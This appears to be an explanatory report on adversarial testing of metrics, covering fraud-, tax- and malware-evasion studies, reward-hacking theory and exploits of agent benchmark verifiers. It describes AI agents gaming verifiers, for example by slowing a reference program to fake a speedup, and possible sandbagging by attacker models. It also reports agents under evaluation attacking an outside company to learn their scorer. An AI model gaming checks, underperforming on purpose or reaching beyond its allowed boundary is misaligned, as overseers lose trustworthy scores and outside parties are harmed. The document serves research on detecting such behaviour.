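Fraud tests too need a reference judgement of whether a record is fraudulent, because a classifier makes no mistake when it accepts a harmless one. In FRAUD-RLA, the features that the attacker doesn't control come from fraudulent transactions, which is some reason to treat the resulting record as fraudulent. This reason weakens as the attacker controls more features.

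The public dataset of real payments contains mathematical mixtures of the original features, so outsiders can't tell which numbers a fraudster could influence. Lunghi and colleagues assigned these features to the three groups at random. If one number mixes the amount with the card's history, a fraudster can't set it freely, and the combination that passed the classifier may not match any payment a person could make. Only the simulated data keeps the meaning of each feature.

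*An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection based on Generative Adversarial Network* (Pang and Li, 2025) reports the highest attack success rate of these studies, 99% against both a neural network and XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. Pang and Li trained a generator to turn random numbers into artificial claims. The generator's reward came from a surrogate, a model that stands in for the insurer's classifier. The attacker needed to see only the classifier's output, not its training data or parameters.

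The generator starts from random numbers rather than a fraudulent claim, although the abstract describes subtly modifying real records. The described method doesn't ensure that the result is fraudulent or check that its fields are consistent with each other. If the generator produced a record of a minor accident with a small payout, the classifier should accept it, but the test would count that as a successful attack.

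This could easily have happened, because both classifiers gave the most weight to how serious the incident was. A generator could learn to describe minor incidents, which would probably earn a fraudster very little. To rule this out, Pang and Li would have had to start from known frauds, keep the facts that make them fraudulent, and check that the claimed amount stayed high. The 99% result shows that the generator can find records the classifiers accept, which is much weaker than showing that it can get frauds paid.

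The data and the classifiers weaken the result further. The dataset is public and has only 1,000 records, of which 200 were used for testing. The paper's title refers to medical insurance, but fields such as the vehicle claim suggest that the data is about car insurance. The neural network performed poorly even before the attack, with an F1 score of 0.42 out of 1. F1 combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Pang and Li also define the success rate over batches of generated records rather than single claims.

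Pang and Li compare their attack with older ones by how far each lowers the classifier's accuracy. Their attack lowered it to 1%, while random noise lowered the neural network's from 75% to about 30% and XGBoost's from 81% to 7%. But accuracy also falls when a classifier flags an honest claim, which doesn't help a fraudster. XGBoost was less robust to noise than the neural network, which suggests that Lunghi and colleagues' finding about forests doesn't extend to every classifier made of decision trees.

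### Tax schemes that have to save money

Older work on tax builds in the profit motive. US auditors changed their checks to catch a tax shelter called BOSS, but the new checks missed a variant known as Son of BOSS. *Detecting tax evasion* (Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues, 2016), from MIT and the MITRE Corporation, describes a system meant to anticipate such variants by evolving tax schemes and audit rules against each other. The paper focuses on schemes that use partnerships because US authorities attributed $91 billion of the estimated $450 billion in tax not paid on time in 2006 to income hidden in layers of partnerships and similar entities.

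A scheme is a sequence of transactions between taxpayers and partnerships. A simulator applies simplified tax law to each transaction, checks that it is possible (nobody can sell something they don't own, for instance) and works out the deductible loss, L, that the scheme creates. The auditor's side is a score sheet, which gives each type of suspicious event a weight. The weights add up to 1, to reflect limited resources for auditing. The audit score, s, adds up the weights of the events in the scheme and represents the chance of an audit. The scheme's fitness is:

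L × (1 − s)

The score sheet's fitness is the negative of the scheme's fitness. A good scheme therefore creates a large loss without attracting attention, and a good score sheet gives high scores to the schemes that create the largest losses.

The two sides evolve at the same time. In every generation, the system tests each scheme against half of the current score sheets, copies the fittest schemes with small random changes, and combines parts of some of them. It does the same with the score sheets. The example below uses invented numbers and two score sheets, which put most of their weight on different events.

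| Scheme | Loss created | Suspicious event | Fitness if A has weight 0.8 and B 0.2 | Fitness if A has weight 0.2 and B 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | A | 20 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | B | 64 | 16 |
| 3 | 70 | None on the sheet | 70 | 70 |

With only schemes 1 and 2, the contest can cycle. When most schemes trigger event B, the score sheets shift their weight to B. Scheme 1 then spreads, the weight shifts to A, and scheme 2 returns. Scheme 3 causes a smaller loss, but no score sheet can catch it, so it tends to take over once it appears.

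Hemberg and colleagues tested this with iBOB, a known scheme that makes a taxable gain disappear on paper. They first left out any audit item that could catch it, and ran the contest 100 times for 100 generations each. iBOB emerged in 34% of the runs. Usually, more obvious schemes spread first, the score sheets adapted to catch them, and then iBOB took over. In other runs, the audit side won early or the two sides kept oscillating. Hemberg and colleagues expected most runs to reach iBOB if continued longer.

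The researchers then added an audit item that covered iBOB, to test whether the score sheets would come to use it. In another experiment, one item always had to have zero weight, so the auditors could never watch everything at once. The paper reports the expected oscillation between evasion and enforcement.

The tax system handles realism better than the insurance attack, because an impossible transaction fails in the simulator and a scheme that saves no tax has no fitness. *Modeling tax evasion with genetic algorithms* (Warner, Wijesinghe and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier version that also accounted for the expected penalty. But the researchers gave the 2016 system the parties and assets that iBOB needs, so it rediscovered a known scheme under favourable conditions. The system used no taxpayer data, which avoids privacy problems but leaves no way to tell whether a scheme's score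 resembles its real chance of an audit.

The simulation also contains no honest taxpayers, so a score sheet is not penalized for giving a legitimate transaction a high score. Only the total weight restrains it. The fittest score sheet could therefore be a poor guide for a tax authority with millions of ordinary returns to process. The repair loops for agent benchmarks had a similar problem, and their designers added a solver to check that honest work still passed.

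*Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms* (Bhattacharya, 2025), an MIT master's thesis, replaces random variation with two language models, one acting as a tax planner and the other as an auditor that writes detection patterns. The planner consistently found iBOB and also found variants more effective than those previously known. The two sides again oscillated. Finding iBOB is less impressive for a language model than for random search, because public documents describe the scheme and the model may have learned about it in training. The stronger variants are more interesting, though a tax lawyer would have to judge whether they would work outside the simulation.

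*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025) tests whether language models can check, complete and invent strategies for reducing tax, and reports that one strategy was entirely new. It also notes that models do well on self-contained tax questions but give mixed results on tasks closer to legal practice.

### Attacks on antivirus products

In malware detection, researchers can test attacks on commercial products instead of their own classifiers. The attacker changes a malicious program so that the antivirus software classifies it as harmless. The evasion rate is the share of modified files that the product misses, counting only files it detected in their original form.

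Kozák and Jureček (2023), in *Combining Generators of Adversarial Malware Examples to Increase Evasion Rate*, tested five published attackers on 2,000 malicious Windows programs. Each attacker altered each program until it fooled a freely available research classifier or the attacker ran out of attempts. They then submitted the altered files to ten leading antivirus products. They list results for nine, because two products from the same company gave identical results, and the averages in the table are based on those nine.

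| Attacker | Average evasion rate | Range across products |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AMG, choosing changes at random | 11.7% | 2.2–34.5% |
| AMG, trained | 2.5% | 0.4–4.0% |
| Partial DOS | 2.5% | 0.4–7.9% |
| MAB-Malware | 2.2% | 1.0–7.1% |
| FGSM | 0.7% | 0.1–1.9% |

These rates are far below those in the attackers' original papers. According to Kozák and Jureček's review of earlier work, MAB-Malware had evaded one research classifier 97.7% of the time and commercial products up to 48.3% of the time. Here it used the research classifier as a surrogate, and only about 2% of its files got past the commercial products. The samples and products also differed, so the use of a surrogate can't explain the whole gap. Still, a high success rate against a surrogate is weak evidence that an attack would work on the system a criminal would face. The same applies to the insurance attack, which Pang and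 Li never tested on an insurer's system.

Surprisingly, random changes worked better than trained ones. The trained version of AMG may have learned to exploit weaknesses in the research classifier that the commercial products didn't share. The random version may also have needed more changes to fool that classifier, making the files harder for other detectors to recognise.

If so, more of its files may also have stopped working. Kozák and Jureček didn't check whether the altered programs still ran. They relied on the attackers' designers for this, but acknowledged that many had confirmed it only in theory, which tests had shown to be insufficient. A broken program is no longer a threat, so an antivirus product that lets it through hasn't made a dangerous mistake. One earlier generator had a near-perfect evasion rate, but it only changed a list of the program's features, and its designers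 gave no method for turning the list back into software.

Kozák and Jureček's main finding is that different attackers complement each other. When they gave one attacker the files that another had failed to disguise, the best pair reached an average evasion rate of 15.9%. Running the same attacker twice helped only marginally. The largest relative increase, 8,650%, was a rise from only 0.11% to about 9.6% on one product.

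Evasion rates also varied widely between products. The best pair got 44.8% of its files past the weakest product, while no pair got more than 3.5% past the strongest. All these tests covered only static analysis, which examines a file without running it. Full antivirus products also monitor what a program does, so the evasion rates overstate how often an attack would succeed on a protected computer. The rates also date from 2023, and the products have changed since then.

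### Whether retraining reduces losses

A natural next step is to train the classifier on the attacks that fooled it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Evasion Generative Adversarial Network for Botnet Detection* (Randhawa, Aslam and colleagues, 2022) does this for botnets, which are networks of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely. Its system, RELEVAGAN, trains a classifier to identify botnet connections from statistics about each connection. It trains the classifier alongside two attacking models. One generates artificial botnet records, and the other uses reinforcement learning to alter real ones.

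In every round, the classifier trains on real records, the artificial ones and any altered records that fooled it. Randhawa and colleagues used three public datasets, each with about 1,700 to 2,600 botnet records among many more normal ones. They reported how many times the reinforcement learning attacker succeeded during the first ten passes through the data, rather than an evasion rate. The attacker had no successes after the eighth pass on any dataset, and none after the third on one of them.

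The classifier learned to stop the attacker it trained against, but that attacker was weak. Randhawa and colleagues let it change a feature only in steps no larger than the feature's smallest value in the dataset, to keep the altered records realistic. They didn't try an attacker from outside the system or train a new one against the finished classifier. As with reward models, resistance to the attack used in training may not carry over to other attacks.

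Small changes don't guarantee realistic traffic either. A connection that lasts 10 seconds and carries 100 packets has a rate of 10 packets per second. RELEVAGAN's attacker can change the rate without changing the duration or the number of packets, which gives a record that no real connection could produce. Randhawa and colleagues didn't generate real traffic to match the altered records, so the classifier may have learned partly to recognise records with inconsistent values.

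The main reported benefit of RELEVAGAN is faster training. It needed fewer passes to reach good detection than an earlier version without the reinforcement learning attacker. But each pass took longer, so whether it saved time overall depended on the dataset.

None of these studies reports losses measured in a field deployment, for example by comparing a bank's losses before and after it retrained its system on generated attacks. Lunghi and colleagues tested no defence against FRAUD-RLA, and Pang and Li only recommend developing defences. The tax score sheets adapt, but only in a simulation. RELEVAGAN reduced its own attacker's successes on public data.

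A lower attack success rate could leave losses almost unchanged. Suppose a bank loses €1 million a month to fraud, and 5% of that comes from frauds like the ones an attacker generates. Even perfect protection against them would save only €50,000 a month. If the retrained classifier also blocked one more genuine payment in every 1,000, and the bank handled 10 million of them a month, it would turn away 10,000 more. To find out whether retraining was worthwhile, the bank would have to measure both fraud losses and blocked genuine payments, preferably by using the old and new classifiers on randomly chosen groups of cards during the same period, because fraud changes from month to month.

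## Exploits the search does not find

When the developers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 audited its tasks, they had an AI agent try once to exploit them, and people reviewed what it did. Zhong and colleagues, who describe this check in their June 2026 paper, ran their own audit and still found exploits in at least 13 of the 89 tasks. Their audit had many more chances to find exploits because it used three models and averaged more than 20 attacks per task.

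If a search finds no exploits, the metric may be sound or the attacker may have been too weak. When a metric only approximates its goal, there is a theoretical reason to suspect that the attacker was too weak.

### Why nearly every imperfect metric is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define exactly when a metric and a goal can conflict. A policy is a rule for how a system behaves in each situation, and Π is the set of policies under consideration. J₁(π) is the average total reward that policy π earns under the metric, and J₂(π) is what it earns under the goal. The metric is hackable on Π if Π contains two policies, π and π′, for which:

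J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the score but makes the result worse.

A trivial metric, which gives every policy the same score, can't be hacked, and neither can an equivalent metric, which ranks all policies exactly as the goal does. Skalse and colleagues proved that any other metric is hackable, however closely it follows the goal, when the goal isn't trivial and Π contains all stochastic policies, meaning those that can choose their actions partly at random.

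Their example of a cleaning robot helps to explain why. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each, but the metric counts only the attic and bedroom. This metric is unhackable if the robot never acts at random, because any plan with a higher score cleans at least one more of the counted rooms, which makes up for neglecting the kitchen.

This changes if the robot can toss a coin:

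| Plan | Metric | Goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Always clean the kitchen, and clean the attic half the time | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The first plan scores higher on the metric, but the owner would prefer the second. Without the coin toss, the second plan would clean both rooms every time and the two plans would score the same.

The same argument works in general. Suppose two policies get the same score on a metric, but one serves the goal better. Adding a small chance of some higher- or lower-scoring behaviour to one of them can make the worse policy score higher, and if the chance is small enough, that policy still serves the goal less well. If instead the two policies serve the goal equally well but score differently, a similar change can make the lower-scoring policy serve the goal better while it still scores lower.

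Restricting Π to a finite set of policies, like the robot's eight plans without coin tosses, normally leaves at least one unhackable metric that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the goal. Skalse and colleagues thought that two policies with different behaviour were enough, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition. It treats each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each situation, and requires that the points don't all lie on one line. Two policies are too few because a metric can only rank them as the goal does, reverse them or tie them, which makes it equivalent, hackable or trivial respectively.

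In the finite case, some unhackable metric always exists, but the developer may be using a hackable one. If the robot's metric counted only the attic, it would be hackable even without coin tosses, because it would rank cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

Other restrictions don't help. The theorem still holds if Π contains only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies with almost no randomness, because both sets include continuous ranges of behaviour. The drift penalty in RLHF probably doesn't avoid the theorem either, since it leaves a continuous range of policies around the starting model. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired metric is unhackable, but only for a set of two policies, the starting one and the one that maximises the repaired metric. The proof doesn't cover the other policies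 that training might produce.

The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because its definition counts a metric as hackable if it misranks even one pair, however small the difference. The definition even covers good behaviour that scores low, such as a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, although training is very unlikely to discover that. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition clearly too restrictive. Skalse and colleagues themselves say it is arguably too strict, and they stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

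So a tester can usually assume that the metric has some flaw. The tester still doesn't know whether the flaw is serious enough to allow a real exploit, or how likely a system is to find it. Skalse and colleagues suggest measuring hackability in proportion to the chance of encountering the misranked policies. An attack success rate measures something similar, but only for the attacker used in the test.

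### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose an attacker tries 49 times and never succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with the same probability p, the probability of 49 failures is (1 − p)^49. This equals 5% when p is about 5.9%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the attacker's success rate is below about 6%. The table gives the same bound for other numbers of attempts.

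| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the attacker's success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 49 | 5.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The repair loops for agent benchmarks label a task "robust" after three failures in a row, which rules out very little. (The figure of 63% is only a rough guide for them, because their later attempts use feedback from earlier ones.)

Even a low success rate can matter in training. An attacker that succeeds in 1% of its attempts would find no exploit in 61% of tests with 49 attempts each. A target system with the same rate would find an exploit about 100 times in 10,000 training attempts. The number would normally be higher, because training makes the exploit more likely after each success.

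The bound also applies only to the attacker that made the attempts, with the same instructions and information. For example, task 046 of KernelBench is to speed up average pooling, which replaces each block of numbers with its average. An attacker earned an enormous false speedup on this task by slowing down the reference program. Attackers that could read the verifier's source code used this exploit twice, but no attacker used it in 49 blind attempts.

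Two successes show that the exploit exists, but they are too few to estimate how much the source code helps. Zhong and colleagues point out that a blind attacker could have found the same exploit by thinking about how speedup is calculated. The blind attackers may also have had easier exploits available, which would have given them little reason to look for a cleverer one. On the matrix multiplication task, which uses the same verifier, most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's blind attacks succeeded before any repair.

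Giving the attacker the source code is therefore a sensible precaution, even if the target system will never have access to it. The repair loop on the matrix task supports this. Without source code access or shared repairs, the loop labelled the task robust after two rounds, but Claude Opus 4.7 then succeeded in 61% of its attacks without hints, the same rate as before the repairs. With source code access but no shared repairs, the loop continued until round 8, and the resulting verifier rejected all of Opus's attacks.

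### Shared blind spots

The repairs that failed on the matrix task had worked much better against another attacker. The table gives the success rates of blind attacks without hints, based on 49 attacks by each model.

| Version of the verifier | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 76% | 61% |
| After the blind loop without shared repairs | 20% | 61% |
| After round 5 of the full loop, with overly strict repairs relaxed | 61% | 2% |

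A tester who used only Gemini would have concluded that the blind loop's repairs were quite effective, while one who used only Opus would have considered the round 5 verifier nearly sound. Each model missed weaknesses that the other exploited, so neither was simply the stronger attacker. The researchers scored the same submissions against every version of the verifier, so differences between rounds of attacks can't explain these results.

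This is good evidence for using several different attackers, although it comes from a single task. It also weakens Zhong and colleagues' argument that models of the same generation will mostly overlook the same exploits. Kozák and Jureček's malware tests also support using different attackers, since running two different ones evaded antivirus products more often than running one of them twice.

Using more attackers doesn't help if they all rely on a reference judgement that makes the same mistakes as the metric. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method, Adv-RM, can miss exploits when all its reward models wrongly rate an answer highly. If the attacker earns the first model's score minus ten times the second's, a flattering but false answer that both models score 1.0 would earn 1.0 − 10 × 1.0 = −9. An ordinary sound answer with scores of 0.5 and 0.4 would earn more, at 0.5 − 10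 × 0.4 = −3.5. Training would therefore steer the attacker away from the false answer, even though it is an exploit.

The artificial experiments could miss exploits in a similar way because they used Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model. Bukharin and colleagues later found that this model overrated long texts with gibberish in the middle. Any answer overrated in this way would have counted as good, so the experiments' attack success rates leave out these cases.

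A reference is most useful when it is likely to make different mistakes from the metric. Human annotators seem to have noticed faults that Llama 405B missed in the answers the 70B model favoured, but both annotators and any reward model trained on human preferences may rate flattering answers too highly. Where the task allows it, checking answers against known facts or hidden tests avoids this problem.

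### Searches that keep finding the same exploit

An attacker with a very high success rate may still find only a small share of the possible exploits. Reinforcement learning makes successful behaviour more likely, so an attacker that finds one reliable exploit tends to repeat it. Human annotators confirmed every Adv-RM attack they judged on the Skywork reward model, but the only weakness Bukharin and colleagues report there is that the model overrates answers that repeat the prompt, and it may well have others.

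Repairing the weakness and attacking again forces the search to look for a different exploit. On KernelBench, the full loop ran for 14 rounds, and its attackers were still finding new exploits at the end. Yet from round 8 onwards, the matrix task's verifier rejected every outside attack, including 133 by Gemini that used publicly reported strategies. Zhong and colleagues take this as evidence that the loop finds exploits beyond those already published. It also means that a verifier can reject every attack in a large test while a better-informed attacker is still finding ways to game the same kind of verifier. The comparison isn't exact, because the loop was attacking 100 tasks, whose verifiers had received slightly different repairs.

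Repeated search is limited by the method it uses. Adv-RM's attack stopped working after two rounds, but this may only mean that it had found all the exploits it could. Switching to a different attacker at that point would be more informative than running the same one for longer.

### Instructions that steer the search

The instructions people give an attacker affect what it finds. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, though for ordinary red-teaming rather than tests of metrics. They reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods and found that the instructions varied in 13 ways, including length, the range of harms covered and whether they gave examples.

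They then ran an experiment with instructions from five real exercises. A language model rewrote each one for three types of harm (physical, psychological and harm to a person's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. One attacker wrote 100 attacks for each version, and the researchers tried them all on five models, which made 22,500 attacks. After they removed failed responses, 20,812 remained. A model judge decided whether each attack had succeeded.

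| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Short, medium or long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| General, intermediate or specific description of the harm | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| With or without examples | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With or without a definition of the harm | 15.1%, 18.7% |

Changing the type of harm also shifted the odds of success, typically by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under attack. Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms that participants weren't instructed to look for.

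The results for examples and definitions are less certain than those for the type of harm and the level of detail. Some of the five original instructions had examples and others didn't, so another difference between them could explain the gap. The study also measured how often attacks succeeded rather than how varied they were. An attacker that copies the examples it receives could succeed often while trying few different attacks.

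Some of the findings may not carry over to tests of metrics. Against GLM-5.2, a heavily guarded model, attacks about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with general instructions and 5.3% with specific ones, apparently because explicit requests triggered refusals. A verifier doesn't refuse requests. But the broader conclusion probably still applies, because an attacker given a list of flaws will put much of its effort into that list. BenchJack's eight flaw classes, for instance, come from earlier incidents, so a new kind of exploit may not fit any of them. A tester can reduce this risk by giving some attackers only a general instruction to look for shortcuts.

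Exploit reports from outside the project also help. After the blind repair loop on KernelBench, Gemini's attacks succeeded more than twice as often when the researchers described a publicly reported exploit as when it had to find one itself. So it could carry out exploits it hadn't found on its own. Before the repairs, the descriptions had made its attacks slightly less successful, presumably because easy exploits were still available. Outside reports therefore seem most useful once an attacker can't find more exploits itself, and only if the weaknesses they describe are still open.

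People found some of the reported exploits, and Zhong and colleagues say that such exploits can require creative leaps that AI agents currently miss. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing a test's instructions along with its results, so that readers can tell which attacks the test encouraged. Testers can at least describe the main features of the instructions if publishing them in full would help attackers.

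### Attackers that make weak attempts

An attacker may understand why its last attempt failed and still write a poor follow-up. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, tested this with attacks meant to make AI agents carry out malicious actions. After each failure, a critic diagnosed the problem and a proposer wrote the next attack. The researchers gave these jobs either to the agent that had just resisted the attack or to a separate session of the same model.

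| Critic | Proposer | Attack success rate (share of tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate session | Separate session | 57.3% |
| The agent under attack | Separate session | 63.2% |
| The agent under attack | The agent under attack | 46.2% |

The agent under attack was the better critic because it still had the full context of the failed attempt. When the researchers removed its recorded reasoning, later attacks succeeded 6 to 17 percentage points less often. But the agent was much worse at proposing attacks. When it had to write them against itself, the share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8%.

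Refusals explain only part of the difference. GPT-5.1, running on OpenAI's software for building agents, refused in only 3.6% of tasks, yet the success rate of direct malicious requests fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues say this is consistent with sandbagging (performing below one's ability), but they don't claim to know the model's motive. The separate proposer also kept a history of earlier attacks, which may have contributed to the difference.

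An attacker that tests a verifier isn't asked to attack itself, so the conflict should be weaker. The attacker can still hold back, as Claude Opus 4.6 may have done when it solved so many of the audit's tasks honestly. A refusal or an honest solution is almost no evidence that a verifier resists exploits, so testers should count these separately from attempted exploits that the verifier rejected.

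Splitting the work between two sessions may help here too. The session that just failed could explain what the verifier rejected, and a fresh one could plan the next attempt. Kang and colleagues' results suggest this is worth trying, but they come from attacks on agents, and the benefit might be smaller against a verifier.

### Exploits outside the boundary of the test

Anyone auditing a metric has to decide what counts as part of it. An audit of grading code usually covers the verifier, its files and the environment in which the agent works. Zhong and colleagues deliberately exclude cases in which a developer gives an agent the answers. A developer who controls the software around the agent can get past any check in the verifier, so to prevent this kind of cheating, benchmark organisers would have to control how developers run and submit their agents.

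Agents can also go beyond the boundary on their own. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI took part in an attack on an outside company, Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that their main purpose seemed to be learning how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack didn't improve their scores, because the agents were trying to get around a check that the real grader didn't have.

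An audit of the grader would not have covered Hugging Face's systems, and hardening the grader would not have protected them, because it changes only what earns a high score. An attack success rate would not have counted the incident, since the attack earned no extra points. A test can catch behaviour like this only if it includes everything the agents can reach, such as shared services, other agents and the internet, and records harmful actions even when they don't raise the score. OpenAI responded with more isolated environments, tighter limits on internet access and closer monitoring of its models' reasoning.

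## Distortions that involve no exploit

A metric can mislead people even when none of the systems it scores are gaming it. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) separates the task of tying a metric more closely to its goal from that of preventing people from exploiting the gap that remains between the two. An attacker tests for gaming, so it is much less useful when the gap does damage without anyone exploiting it.

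### The four Goodhart effects

Manheim and Garrabrant classify metric failures by cause. They use "regulator" to mean anyone who pursues a goal by acting on a metric, such as a government, a bank or an AI developer.

| Effect | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also selects for errors that raise the score | The student with the top exam mark was probably lucky as well as able |
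| Extremal | Very high scores occur where the usual link between metric and goal breaks down | A wind gauge reads too low above the speeds it was designed for |
| Causal | The regulator's own action changes the link | Building many windmills changes the wind that justified building them |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals changes the link | People breed cobras for the reward |

An attacker is best at revealing the adversarial effect, since it deliberately games the metric, as the cobra breeder did. But the category also includes cases where nobody fakes anything. Suppose a hospital buys whichever scanner has the highest measured accuracy. A manufacturer that knows this can offer whichever of its most accurate designs has the most expensive spare parts. The scanner's accuracy score is correct, so an attacker looking for inflated scores would find nothing. *Some Comments on "Goodhart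 Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful, which seems right for planning a test.

Extremal errors can arise without an adversary, but an attacker often finds them. Suppose each extra 100 words adds almost one point of quality to short answers, so developers build a metric that gives one point per 100 words. If the true quality of an answer of x hundred words is x − x²/10, the metric is nearly right at 100 words (1 point against 0.9), but at 1,000 words it gives 10 points to an answer worth nothing. An attacker maximising the score will soon reach answers like this. The attack reveals the error only if the reference judgement doesn't fail at the same extremes, as a second metric of the same design would.

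The causal effect is harder for an attacker to reveal because the attacker plays the role of the target system, not the regulator. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of two school tests whose scores are correlated. If a teacher trains general test-taking skills, scores on one test may become a worse guide to scores on the other, even though no student has cheated. The teacher's decision causes this, and an attacker taking the test would never make that decision. The exception is a regulator who changes the score directly, such as a teacher who alters grades. An attacker could find this problem, because an agent with access to the record could alter it too.

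### High scores that are partly luck

The regressional effect appears in the simplest model of a metric:

score = value + noise

Suppose a score is the sum of value and noise, which are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A system that scores 3 has an expected value of 1.5. A value of 1.5 with 1.5 points of noise is about nine times as likely as a value of 3 with no noise, because extreme values are much rarer than moderate ones. In general, the expected value is the score multiplied by the share of score variance that comes from differences in value, which is one half here.

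An inexact metric will always overrate its top scorers, even when nobody has cheated and there is no exploit to find. The score is still useful for choosing between systems, because a higher score means a higher expected value, but it is a mistake to take a top score at face value. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this overrating "cannot be avoided", whereas *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* describes regressional and extremal failures as mistakes that people should be able to avoid. The two views are compatible, because people who know how noisy the metric is can correct for the overrating.

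If the system that scored 3 were measured again with fresh noise, it would score 1.5 on average. Testers should expect this drop even from a system that didn't game the tests, so a lower score on hidden tests isn't enough to show that a system gamed the visible ones.

Some metrics, such as reward models, make repeatable errors, and an attacker can find the largest ones. Fixing those still leaves many small errors spread over ordinary answers. A developer who picks the highest-scoring of 100 honest answers will tend to pick one that the reward model scores slightly too high.

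People can also select for luck by reporting only their best result. If a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model, and chance gives the results a standard deviation of 2 points, the best result will exceed the true level by about 3 points on average. Every result is genuine, and an attacker examining the test would find no flaw in the test itself.

The choice of labels offers even more freedom. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) examines systems that detect intrusions into computer networks. One of them, MAGIC, had a precision (the share of alerts that are correct) of 0.944 under one published set of labels and below 0.001 under another, with the same alerts. Much of the difference arises because the sets differ greatly in how many records are labeled as attacks. A single reported figure can therefore be very misleading, although the comparison doesn't establish which labels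 are right.

### Higher precision with less fraud caught

A bank that measures its fraud team by precision can make the figure rise while protecting its customers less. Here is what might happen if it raises the risk score needed for an alert:

| Threshold | Alerts | Confirmed frauds | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Stricter | 100 | 95 | 95% |

The bank has dropped 100 alerts, 85 of which were frauds. Precision rises because the dropped alerts were somewhat less reliable than the rest, but the bank catches 47% fewer frauds. A manager could make this change in good faith to spare honest customers.

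An attacker told to maximise precision would probably find an extreme version of the same change: raise one alert, for the most blatant fraud, and score 100%. A judge can tell that this score is undeserved only by counting the frauds the system missed. The bank may not know that number, because its investigators review only the alerts.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes this as the problem of selective labels, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. Medical researchers have long known a closely related problem, verification bias, which arises when only some patients receive the test that settles whether they have a disease. At the bank, the 85 frauds are missing from the investigators' records, so confirmed fraud falls from 180 to 95 and fraud itself can appear to have almost halved. Customer complaints will reveal some of the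 missing cases, but often much later.

Missing labels also affect what a model learns. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) simulates an insurer that learns from the claims it investigates. Each claim has two characteristics between 0 and 1, and both make fraud more likely, each with a true weight of 1. An insurer that always investigates the most suspicious claim picks one with both characteristics at 1 every time. It can learn the sum of the weights from these claims, but not how the sum divides between them. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 would fit just as well, but they imply an 82% chance of fraud for a claim with the first characteristic at 1 and the second at 0, when the true chance is 73%.

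After 1,000 investigations, this insurer's estimates had settled on the wrong values. An insurer that chose claims at random but favored suspicious ones learned the right weights. Revelas and colleagues have not proved that this holds in general, and the simulation assumes that a maximally suspicious claim is always available. Real claims vary more, which would reduce the problem.

Late labels can also make a detector look worse than it is. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a case in which only about 17% of flagged users were known fraudsters on the day of the measurement. The platform later banned many of the others for fraud, so the true precision was substantially higher.

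### Goals the metric leaves out

*Constructing Goodhart* gives the example of a nail factory whose output value depends on the number, size and strength of the nails, but whose metric counts only the number. The metric works well for deciding how many machines to buy, because machines affect value only through the number of nails. It fails once the manager can also change the nails' size or strength. How much an omission matters therefore depends on which decisions people base on the metric.

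An attacker could find that making nails thinner yields more of them from the same metal. Whether this is an exploit depends on the judge. A judge instructed to consider strength would reject the thin nails, while one that only checks that the nails exist would accept them. If the factory also pollutes a river, but polluting more wouldn't increase the nail count, the attacker gains nothing by polluting more, and the judge has no standard to apply to the pollution unless someone has told it about the river.

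#### Effort that moves to what counts

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom to AI. An agent divides limited effort between several qualities of its work, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The agent cares partly about the real goal and partly about the evaluation, so it puts extra effort into the measured qualities.

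Suppose an agent has 100 hours to divide between two equally valuable qualities, and each quality equals the square root of the hours spent on it. The agent gives equal weight to the evaluation and the real goal, but the evaluation covers only one quality. That quality then has an effective weight of 1 and the other has 0.5, so the agent spends 80 hours on the evaluated quality and 20 on the other.

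| | Best for the goal | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hours on the measured quality | 50 | 80 |
| Hours on the unmeasured quality | 50 | 20 |
| Measured quality | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| Unmeasured quality | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| Total | 14.1 | 13.4 |

The score rises by 26%, but the total value falls by 5%. All 80 hours go into real work, so a judge has no fake output to reject.

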